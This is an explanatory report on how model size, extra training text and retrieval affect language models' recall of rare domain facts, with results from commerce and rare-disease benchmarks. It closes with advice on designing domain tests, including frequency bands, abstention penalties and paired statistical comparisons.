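*ChineseEcomQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses free answers instead of four options. GPT-4o wrote the questions from commerce texts, and three language models voted on whether each answer was correct. The 1,800 questions fall into ten parts. Some require stored facts, such as what a brand mainly sells, while others require the model to interpret text in the prompt, such as judging whether a product matches a search.

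The table shows how two sizes of Qwen2.5 did on some of the parts.

| Part of the test | 3 billion | 72 billion | Gain per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's intention | 30.0 | 67.8 | 27 |
| Specialist terms of an industry | 14.4 | 46.0 | 23 |
| Brands | 34.1 | 64.7 | 22 |
| Product categories | 41.8 | 66.0 | 18 |
| Relevance of a product to a search | 51.1 | 56.7 | 4 |
| Sorting text by industry | 52.1 | 57.3 | 4 |
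| Average of all ten parts | 41.7 | 62.7 | 15 |

Scores on industry terms and brands, which depend most on stored facts, rose steeply, but scores on shoppers' intentions rose the most. There, the model must work out what somebody wants from a list of attributes. This figure is the least certain because, judging by the percentages, that part seems to have only 90 questions.

Chen and colleagues chose their questions in a way that favours a strong effect of model size. They used web searches to remove facts specific to one platform and searches of Taobao to remove questions that were too basic. The remaining questions cover specialised facts that are documented on the open web. These facts are probably close to the middle of Li's range, where larger models gain most. The test leaves out listings and platform rules, so it can't measure how models do on facts absent from public text.

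Training text matters as much as size in commerce. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 39 per cent of the brand questions correctly, about the same as Qwen2.5 with 7 billion (38 per cent) and far fewer than Qwen2.5 with 72 billion (65 per cent). Chen and colleagues found that models from Chinese companies, which have probably trained on more Chinese commerce text, generally did better.

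Among the eleven closed models, nine averaged between 61 and 69 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came just below them with 61. Most of the developers don't publish model sizes, so the range of parameters this band covers is unknown. The band is narrow partly because averaging hides models' different strengths. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 80 per cent on brands and 43 on intentions, while GLM-4-Plus, from a Chinese developer, scored 78 and 72. Chen and colleagues also dropped questions that all of their trial models could answer, but this can't have caused the narrow band, because removing correct answers that those models share widens the gaps between their percentages.

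Giving the models documents from a search system reduced the effect of size. On the brand and category questions, it raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 52 to 80 per cent and that of the 72-billion-parameter model from 65 to 82. Much of the larger model's advantage on these questions therefore came from content that the smaller one lacked or could not recall.

Reasoning hurt some small models. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 17 per cent of the brand questions correctly, compared with 38 per cent for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. GPT-4o classified 68 per cent of its reasoning on brands and categories as introducing false facts, compared with 26 per cent of R1's. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that invented facts in a model's reasoning often go with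 wrong answers.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best average on ChineseEcomQA in 2025, at 74.0 per cent. In November 2026, the best general model that Xie and colleagues tested, which has 770 billion parameters, scored 74.7 per cent. They used a different model to mark the answers, so such a small difference means little. Still, the lack of clear progress is consistent with Li's finding that newer models recall hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. Some of the questions that models still miss may also be ambiguous or wrong.

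### Why OxyEcomBench scores lie close together

*OxyEcomBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on about 6,300 questions from JD.com in Chinese and English. The 29 tasks cover the work of platform operators, merchants and customers, and many include pictures. The best four models scored between 67.9 and 69.1 per cent. Qwen3.5's score rose only from 52.9 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 68.0 per cent with 397 billion, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

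*OxyEcomBench* attributes the narrow range of scores to a lack of commerce knowledge, which prevents generally stronger models from using their advantage. The mix of tasks explains at least part of it, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that model size can hardly matter. On single questions about commerce knowledge, the models averaged 96 per cent, and even the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 95. They averaged 23 per cent when the questions formed a conversation, and 3 per cent when predicting from text what a customer will buy.

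The domain-specific knowledge group combines the two kinds of knowledge question with sorting products into categories, where most models score about 90 per cent. Qwen3.5 gained 2 points per tenfold increase in size on this group, compared with 12 on compliance and quality control, where a model mostly inspects pictures. The 2-point gain does not show that size hardly affects commerce knowledge, because most models were close to the ceiling on two of the group's three tasks and the third was very hard for nearly all of them.

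Many other tasks put all the evidence in the prompt. Judging whether a review is positive takes language skills, and judging whether a photographed product is damaged takes good vision. Knowing rare facts hardly helps with either.

One odd result also narrows the range. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters scored 68 per cent on the conversations, while every other model scored between 15 and 32. Its average is 67.6, within half a point of a Qwen3.5 model twelve times its size. With a typical score on the conversations, its average would be about 66.

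### Continued training on commerce text

The clearest way to separate the effects of knowledge and size is to give models of two sizes the same additional text. In *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce*, Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained both models on another trillion tokens and called the results e-Llama. Half the tokens were commerce text, mostly listings and reviews from eBay, where the team works. The other half was general text, meant to preserve the models' existing knowledge.

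The team wrote five tests based on listings. In two, the model had to produce an answer. In the other three, it had to give the right statement a higher probability than three wrong ones. The table shows accuracy in English.

| Test | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after | 70 billion, before | 70 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete an attribute of a listing | 36.5 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
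| Spot the listing with correct attributes | 61.8 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 79.5 |
| Spot the actual selling price | 50.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 65.7 |
| Name a category's most common attribute values | 27.4 | 37.8 | 35.2 | 49.9 |
| Pick a category's most common attribute value | 55.3 | 67.4 | 61.9 | 71.5 |
| Average | 46.2 | 58.9 | 53.1 | 65.2 |

For commerce knowledge, extra training on the right text improved scores more than a ninefold increase in parameters did. The training raised the smaller model's average by 13 points and the larger one's by 12. The larger model led the smaller by only 7 points before the training and 6 points after it. The adapted 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 70-billion-parameter model on every test, though by only 0.3 points on prices.

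It's less clear how much of the gain came from rare facts. In a shorter trial with 30 billion tokens, a tenth of them about commerce, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rose from 45.9 to 55.6 on the English tests. The full trillion tokens brought it to 59.9. About 3 billion tokens of commerce text therefore produced about 70 per cent of the gain that 500 billion did. A model can learn from that much text how eBay sellers fill in their listings and which values are usual, but it would take far more text for individual products to appear repeatedly.

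Size still affected how much the models learned. The smaller model's test scores stopped improving after about a fifth of the training, while the larger one kept improving on commerce. The larger model's lead in naming a category's most common values, which requires recall without options to choose from, also widened from 8 to 12 points. The smaller model lost more general ability, falling from 17.2 to 12.6 on a set of hard tests, while the larger one fell from 29.7 to 28.7. Herold and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's size and differences between their general text and Meta's may both have contributed. The losses are consistent with evidence that small models forget more of what they knew when they learn new material.

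Two later studies also found that commerce text matters. *RexBERT* (2026) studies much smaller models that represent text for search and product matching. It concludes that such models are limited more by their exposure to the right long-tail products and attributes than by their capacity, although the models it compared differed in more than size. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) used e-Llama as the text component of models that also process images. These models did better on commerce tasks than versions built on the original Llama, and about the same on general tasks. Larger text components also helped, up to a point that varied with the task.

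### Specialised skill and stored knowledge

The results of Xie and colleagues show that skill and knowledge can differ widely within one set of models. The team continued training Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on 447 billion tokens, nearly half of them about commerce, and then trained them further on specific tasks. On 28 commerce tests, their largest model averaged 74.4 per cent, while the best of five general models with 180 to 770 billion parameters averaged 73.2.

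One of the 28 tests concerns knowledge of products, brands and industry standards, and there the order reversed.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Score on commerce knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| Specialised | 2 | 38.6 |
| Specialised | 4 | 51.4 |
| Specialised | 9 | 59.4 |
| Specialised | 35 | 67.1 |
| General (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | 180 | 78.9 |
| General (HY4) | 770 | 85.2 |

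Among the specialised models, the score rose by about 22 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The 35-billion model, a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, still beat the dense 9-billion model by 8 points, as expected if facts are spread over all the parameters. The commerce training added little knowledge at a given size. Without reasoning, the specialised 9-billion model scored 59.4, compared with 55.8 for the general Qwen3.5 of the same size, and with reasoning the difference was 1.2 points. The same training raised the 9-billion model's scores by 13 points on matching products and by 10 on locating items in pictures.

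The knowledge test is private, so outsiders can't check how rare its facts are, and the general models come from several developers with different training text. The small gain at 9 billion parameters doesn't contradict the e-Llama results, because the eBay tests use the same kind of listing that the e-Llama models trained on, while the knowledge test covers products, brands and standards more broadly. A small specialised model can therefore be the better choice for comparing two listings and still do much worse on questions about the products' brands.

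## What a domain test score measures, and how to design the test

Xie and colleagues' specialised models compared products well but knew little about brands, and an average over all their commerce tests would hide this difference. Any score for a specialised field combines skill at the field's tasks with knowledge of its facts, and knowledge of facts depends most directly on model size. Evaluators therefore need to know how far a ranking of models reflects size alone.

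### From model size to a domain ranking

The argument has four steps:

1. Larger models recall more rare facts than smaller ones.
2. Tests of a specialised field contain many rare facts.
3. Part of the ranking on such a test is therefore a ranking by size.
4. General tests ask mostly for common facts and reasoning, so their scores overstate what small models know about the field.

The experiments on size and repetition support the first step well. For the second, *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) counts how many documents in PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, mention both the subject and the object of each of 102,167 triples from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms. About 85 per cent of the triples had fewer than ten such documents, and fewer than 1 per cent had a thousand or more. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on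 PubMed, was 23 per cent less accurate, in relative terms, on the rarest group than on the most common one.

This count describes the field, but a test may sample it unevenly. Badhe and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks take many questions from exams and Wikipedia trivia, which favour widely documented facts. ECKGBench also has many questions that a model can answer from common knowledge. The second step therefore holds only for tests that include the field's rarer facts.

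The fourth step depends on the difference between skills and facts. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training fits more skill into the same number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion one from 2023 on MMLU. Li compared models by release date and found no such progress on obscure facts. A buyer who replaces the older model with the newer one because their MMLU scores match would get a tenth of the parameters and lose about 16 points on Li's test.

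### Diagnoses sorted by rarity

A medical test shows how this can happen. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models lists of findings from real patient records, such as seizures or short stature, and checked whether the first disease each model named was correct. They reported results separately for ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, and for less rare ones. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

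| System | Total parameters | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 40.5 | 4.2 |
| OpenBioLLM | 70 billion | 40.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 40.5 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 48.2 | 18.6 |
| Matching program | – | 31.4 | 25.6 |

The first three models did equally well on the less rare diseases, but on the ultra-rare ones the largest was almost four times as accurate as the smallest. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token, about as many as the whole Qwen model has, so the result also fits the evidence that a model's total number of parameters matters more for recall than the number it uses per token.

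The exact tie is partly luck. The sample probably contains only about 225 less rare cases, so each of those scores is uncertain by about 6 points. The three models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. OpenBioLLM allows a cleaner comparison because its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions were trained by the same recipe. The larger version scored only about 3 points higher on ultra-rare diseases, 6.7 per cent against 3.6. Both versions failed nearly all of these cases, and a band that is too hard for both models shows little effect of size.

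Prevalence is also only a proxy for how often a disease appears in text. When the researchers compared diseases that appear in text about equally often, the gap between rare and less rare diseases remained, but they had too few matched pairs to draw a firm conclusion.

The matching program, which contains no language model, compares a patient's findings with stored profiles of 8,553 diseases. It did better on ultra-rare diseases than any of the language models. However, some profiles may draw on the same publications as the patient records, and the program's accuracy could be as low as 5 per cent under a stricter check for this overlap. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, a system that can look up the disease can solve many of these cases.

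### Skills that need no rare facts

One objection to the argument is that much of the work in a field is reasoning over common facts, such as applying a well-known legal principle. The second step of the argument fails on a test made of such tasks.

Model size can still affect the ranking when the test supplies the facts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) gave two Llama 3.1 models the document that contained the answer to each question. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 66 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter model answered 91 per cent. On questions about companies' financial reports, they scored 44 and 57 per cent. The larger model had also been trained to follow instructions, and the smaller one had not, so size may not explain the whole gap. A gap between a small and a large model on a domain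 test therefore does not prove that knowledge of rare facts caused it, and the test needs separate questions for skill and knowledge.

### Systems that look facts up

Another objection is that companies rarely use a model on its own. Most systems can search documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. If the system finds the right page, it matters less whether the model has stored the fact.

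The evidence for this is strong, especially for rare facts. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) asked five open models to complete Wikidata facts, with and without passages from Wikipedia. They sorted the facts by how often the two entities in each fact appear in the same sentence. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from two models from Mistral, one with 7 billion parameters and the other, Mixtral, with 47 billion.

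| Frequency of the fact | Mistral 7B alone | Mixtral alone | Mistral 7B with passages | Mixtral with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 47.2 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Middle | 21.6 | 38.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Long tail | 8.2 | 16.2 | 56.2 | 56.8 |

The larger model led by 8 to 17 points without passages, and by less than 2 points in every band with them. Retrieval added 48 points to the smaller model's score on long-tail facts and 20 points on the most frequent ones. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' earlier result for GPT-Neo.

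The experiment probably overstates how well retrieval usually closes the gap. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, summarised the passages and picked out the relevant evidence before either model saw them, so both models received the same help with reading. The facts also came from Wikidata, and Wikipedia is likely to cover most of them. A company's own documents may be harder to search.

Systems that use retrieval can still give false answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that commercial legal research tools with retrieval gave false information on 17 to 33 per cent of queries in one evaluation, while general-purpose models did so on at least 58 per cent in another. Badhe and colleagues add that search systems can favour documents about popular subjects, and that retrieval can worsen answers to questions the model could have answered without it. Closed-book rankings matter less for deployed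 systems that use retrieval, but evaluators still need to know what the model does when the search finds nothing useful.

### Choosing and sorting the questions

An evaluator should sort the questions into frequency bands and report a score for each. Badhe and colleagues give an example from medical imaging of how a single average can mislead, in which high overall accuracy hides consistent failure on a rare but aggressive type of cancer. Document counts from a large open corpus are usually a better basis for the bands than Wikipedia page views.

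A fact that is rare on the web may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science, so experts should choose the facts, and document counts should only be used to sort them. In some fields, sorting by place is also useful. *Place Matters* (2025) found that models invent legal facts at different rates in different jurisdictions, and warns that a good result in one may not carry over to another. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that models do worse on local courts and on less prominent cases.

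Questions about rare facts need the most careful checking. In Li's audit, about 12 per cent of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers used a name that could refer to several things. When Li tried to add other kinds of obscure fact, between a third and nearly half of the candidates failed a check against the web. Some questions also have several correct answers. Yi and colleagues found this common among rare clinical facts, since one disease can have many associated conditions. If the answer key accepts only one of them, the other correct answers count as errors, and the model appears to know less about rare facts than it does.

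To measure the effect of size, the evaluator should compare models within one family, because models from different developers also differ in training text. The evaluator should report the gain per tenfold increase in size for each band. The gain on the whole test is the average of these gains, weighted by each band's share of the questions, so a published total is of little use to a company whose customers ask a different mix. With the separate gains, the company can calculate the total for its own mix.

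The test should ask each question in both free-answer and multiple-choice form. A model can often recognise an answer it can't produce, and it can also pick the right option by luck or elimination. Free answers show what a user would get, and questions the model gets right only in multiple-choice form point to facts it may have stored but failed to recall.

Evaluators should also run each question in three conditions: without documents, with the correct document in the prompt, and with whatever the system's own search returns. The first measures recall, and the second shows whether the model can use the information when given it. The difference in score between the second and third shows how much accuracy the system loses by relying on its own search.

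Finally, the evaluator should keep private facts and facts newer than the training text in a separate group, because including them in a closed-book score would lower every model's result and make the effect of size look smaller. The separate group can serve as a control. If a model answers 15 per cent of these questions correctly without documents, it did so by guessing or inference, and it probably reached some of its correct answers on other rare facts the same way.

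### Scoring abstentions

Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth may give partial credit. Training models to do well on such tests rewards guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

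The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, it gains on average by answering only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

A target of 50 per cent means a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75 per cent target, but its formula gives 3.) The right target depends on how much harm an error could do. A wrong launch year for a kettle matters little, but a wrong safety rating may lead to an injury.

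Whatever the test is meant to measure, the evaluator should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then apply their own penalty for wrong answers and see whether a low score comes from missing knowledge or from a cautious refusal policy, which lowered the scores of some newer models on Li's test.

A model that knows very little can't reach high accuracy by abstaining unless it abstains on nearly every question. If a model would get a share p of all questions right but answers only a share c of them, its accuracy on those it answers can't exceed p/c. The best of the eight small general models that Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested was right on 4.6 per cent of ultra-rare diseases. If it answered only the tenth of cases where it was most confident, it would be right on at most 46 per cent of them, even if they included every case it could get right.

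### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator tests two models from one family, with 8 and 80 billion parameters, on 600 free-answer questions about commerce, 200 in each of three frequency bands. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Band | 8 billion, no documents | 80 billion, no documents | 8 billion, correct document | 80 billion, correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
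| Common | 94 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Middle | 71 | 77 | 88 | 90 |
| Rare | 30 | 38 | 78 | 81 |
| Average | 65 | 70 | 87 | 89 |

Both models fail most of the rare questions, although their closed-book averages of 65 and 70 per cent suggest they are fairly knowledgeable. One model is exactly ten times the size of the other, so the gain per tenfold increase in size is the difference between their scores, which is 1 point for common facts, 6 for the middle band and 8 for rare facts. If 70 per cent of a shop's real questions concern rare facts, 20 per cent fall in the middle band and 10 per cent are common, the expected scores fall to about 45 and 52 per cent, and the gain from size rises from 5 points to about 7.

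The next question is whether the 8-point gain on rare facts could be chance. If the evaluator treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

The difference of 0.08 is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. By this calculation, the evaluator couldn't rule out that the models are equally good on rare facts.

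But the samples are not independent, because both models answered the same 200 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose the rare band breaks down as follows.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 48 | 12 |
| Small model wrong | 28 | 112 |

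The small model still has 60 correct answers (30 per cent) and the large one 76 (38 per cent). On 160 questions the models were both right or both wrong, and as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, such questions carry no information about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 40. If b is the number that only the large model got right and c the number that only the small one did, the test statistic is

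$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|28-12|-1)^2}{40} \approx 5.6$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence now favours the larger model. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version of the test to evaluate a Yiddish language model. This version treats each of the 40 questions as a coin toss, in which case a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 1.7 per cent of the time. The standard error of the paired difference is about 3.1 points instead of 4.7, which puts the gain between roughly 2 and 14 points.

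Pairing helps only if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If only the large model were right on 53 questions and only the small one on 37, the scores would still be 38 and 30 per cent, but the statistic would be only 2.5. Two published percentages therefore aren't enough to judge a difference, so evaluators should release each model's answer to each question.

Testing several bands or models also makes a false alarm more likely. With three bands, a cautious evaluator would divide the 5 per cent threshold by three and require about 1.7 per cent in each. The rare band only just meets this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models. In its comparison of six open models on 1,497 shared questions, claims about their ranking held up only after allowing for both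 the pairing and the number of comparisons.

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who ignores the pairing needs about 550 questions in the rare band for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point gain like this one. Using the pairing reduces this to about 240, if the models overlap as much as they do in the table above.

Suppose the small model abstained on 100 of the rare questions and got 40 wrong, while the large model always answered and got 124 wrong. With no penalty, the large model leads by 76 points to 60. With a confidence target of 50 per cent, each error loses a point, and the small model leads by 20 points to −48. For a shop that would rather give a customer no answer than a wrong one, the small model is the better choice, even though it recalls fewer facts.

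### A larger model, search or further training

The pattern of results across the bands and conditions suggests what to try first.

| Result of the test | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low without documents, high with the correct one | The model lacks the fact or fails to recall it | Search |
| Low on free answers, high on multiple choice | The model stored the fact but can't recall it, or the options give it away | Reasoning, or training in recall |
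| Low even with the correct document | Weak reading or reasoning | A larger or newer model, or training on the task |
| High with the correct document, low with the system's own search | The search misses the document | A better search system |
| Low only on private or recent facts | The training text never contained them | Search over the company's own records |

In the invented example, the correct document adds 48 points to the small model's score on rare facts, while a tenfold increase in size adds 8. The shop should therefore spend on search before paying for a larger model. If its search finds the correct document only half the time, the gain will be much smaller than 48 points, which is why the test needs the third condition. The case for a larger model is strongest when the small one still fails when given the correct document, as in Lin and colleagues' tests.

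Further training is another option, and recent methods have made it much more effective. Lin and colleagues developed Active Reading, in which a language model proposes ways to study a document, such as rephrasing it, linking its facts to others or writing quiz questions. The model then applies each of them, and the researchers train on the resulting text. They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 3,449 factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The model answered 7 per cent correctly before further training, 16 per cent after repeated training on the original documents and 66 per cent after Active Reading. Without further training, it also answered 66 per cent correctly when the document was in its prompt.

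That result covers about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia, and recall fell substantially when the team trained on 4 or 16 times as many documents. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in more general text. They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered 23.5 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 7.3 per cent for the original model and 17.1 per cent for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. For obscure facts in a known source, the right training text therefore improved scores more than a fiftyfold increase in parameters did. On TriviaQA, which contains more common facts, the small model improved only from 64 to 69 per cent, while the larger model scored 83 per cent.

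Training and retrieval also work well together. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a mix of generated documents and generated questions and answers. On tests about stories, medical records and company finances, these models beat ordinary retrieval in five of six cases. The average relative gain was only 2.6 per cent, or less than 2 points on a score of 65. When the trained models also used retrieval, the gain was 9.1 per cent. *AFCS* (2026), which extracts facts from a source and generates training text for each, likewise treats retrieval as a complement to training.

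Smaller models still need more training text to learn the same documents. Han and colleagues estimated that, to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion parameters needs generated text 102 times as long as the original documents, and a model with 1.7 billion needs text 813 times as long as the originals. Both figures are extrapolated from a fitted line, beyond the amounts of text used in that comparison. They are plausible, since *SPA* (2026), a simpler method for adding knowledge, used about 350 times the source length in one test. Even at 102 times, a catalogue of 100 million tokens would require about 10 billion tokens of training text, and the shop would have to generate more whenever products changed. Training is therefore better suited to stable knowledge, such as materials and brand histories, than to prices and stock.

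Engineers can also change a fact by editing a model's parameters, which takes less computation than training on new text. Yi and colleagues tested this on rare clinical facts. With ROME, the editing method that generalised best, the edited model gave the new fact 98 per cent of the time when the question used the wording of the edit, but only 68 per cent when it used other words. Evaluators of edited or further trained models should therefore ask about each fact in wordings that the edit or training did not use.
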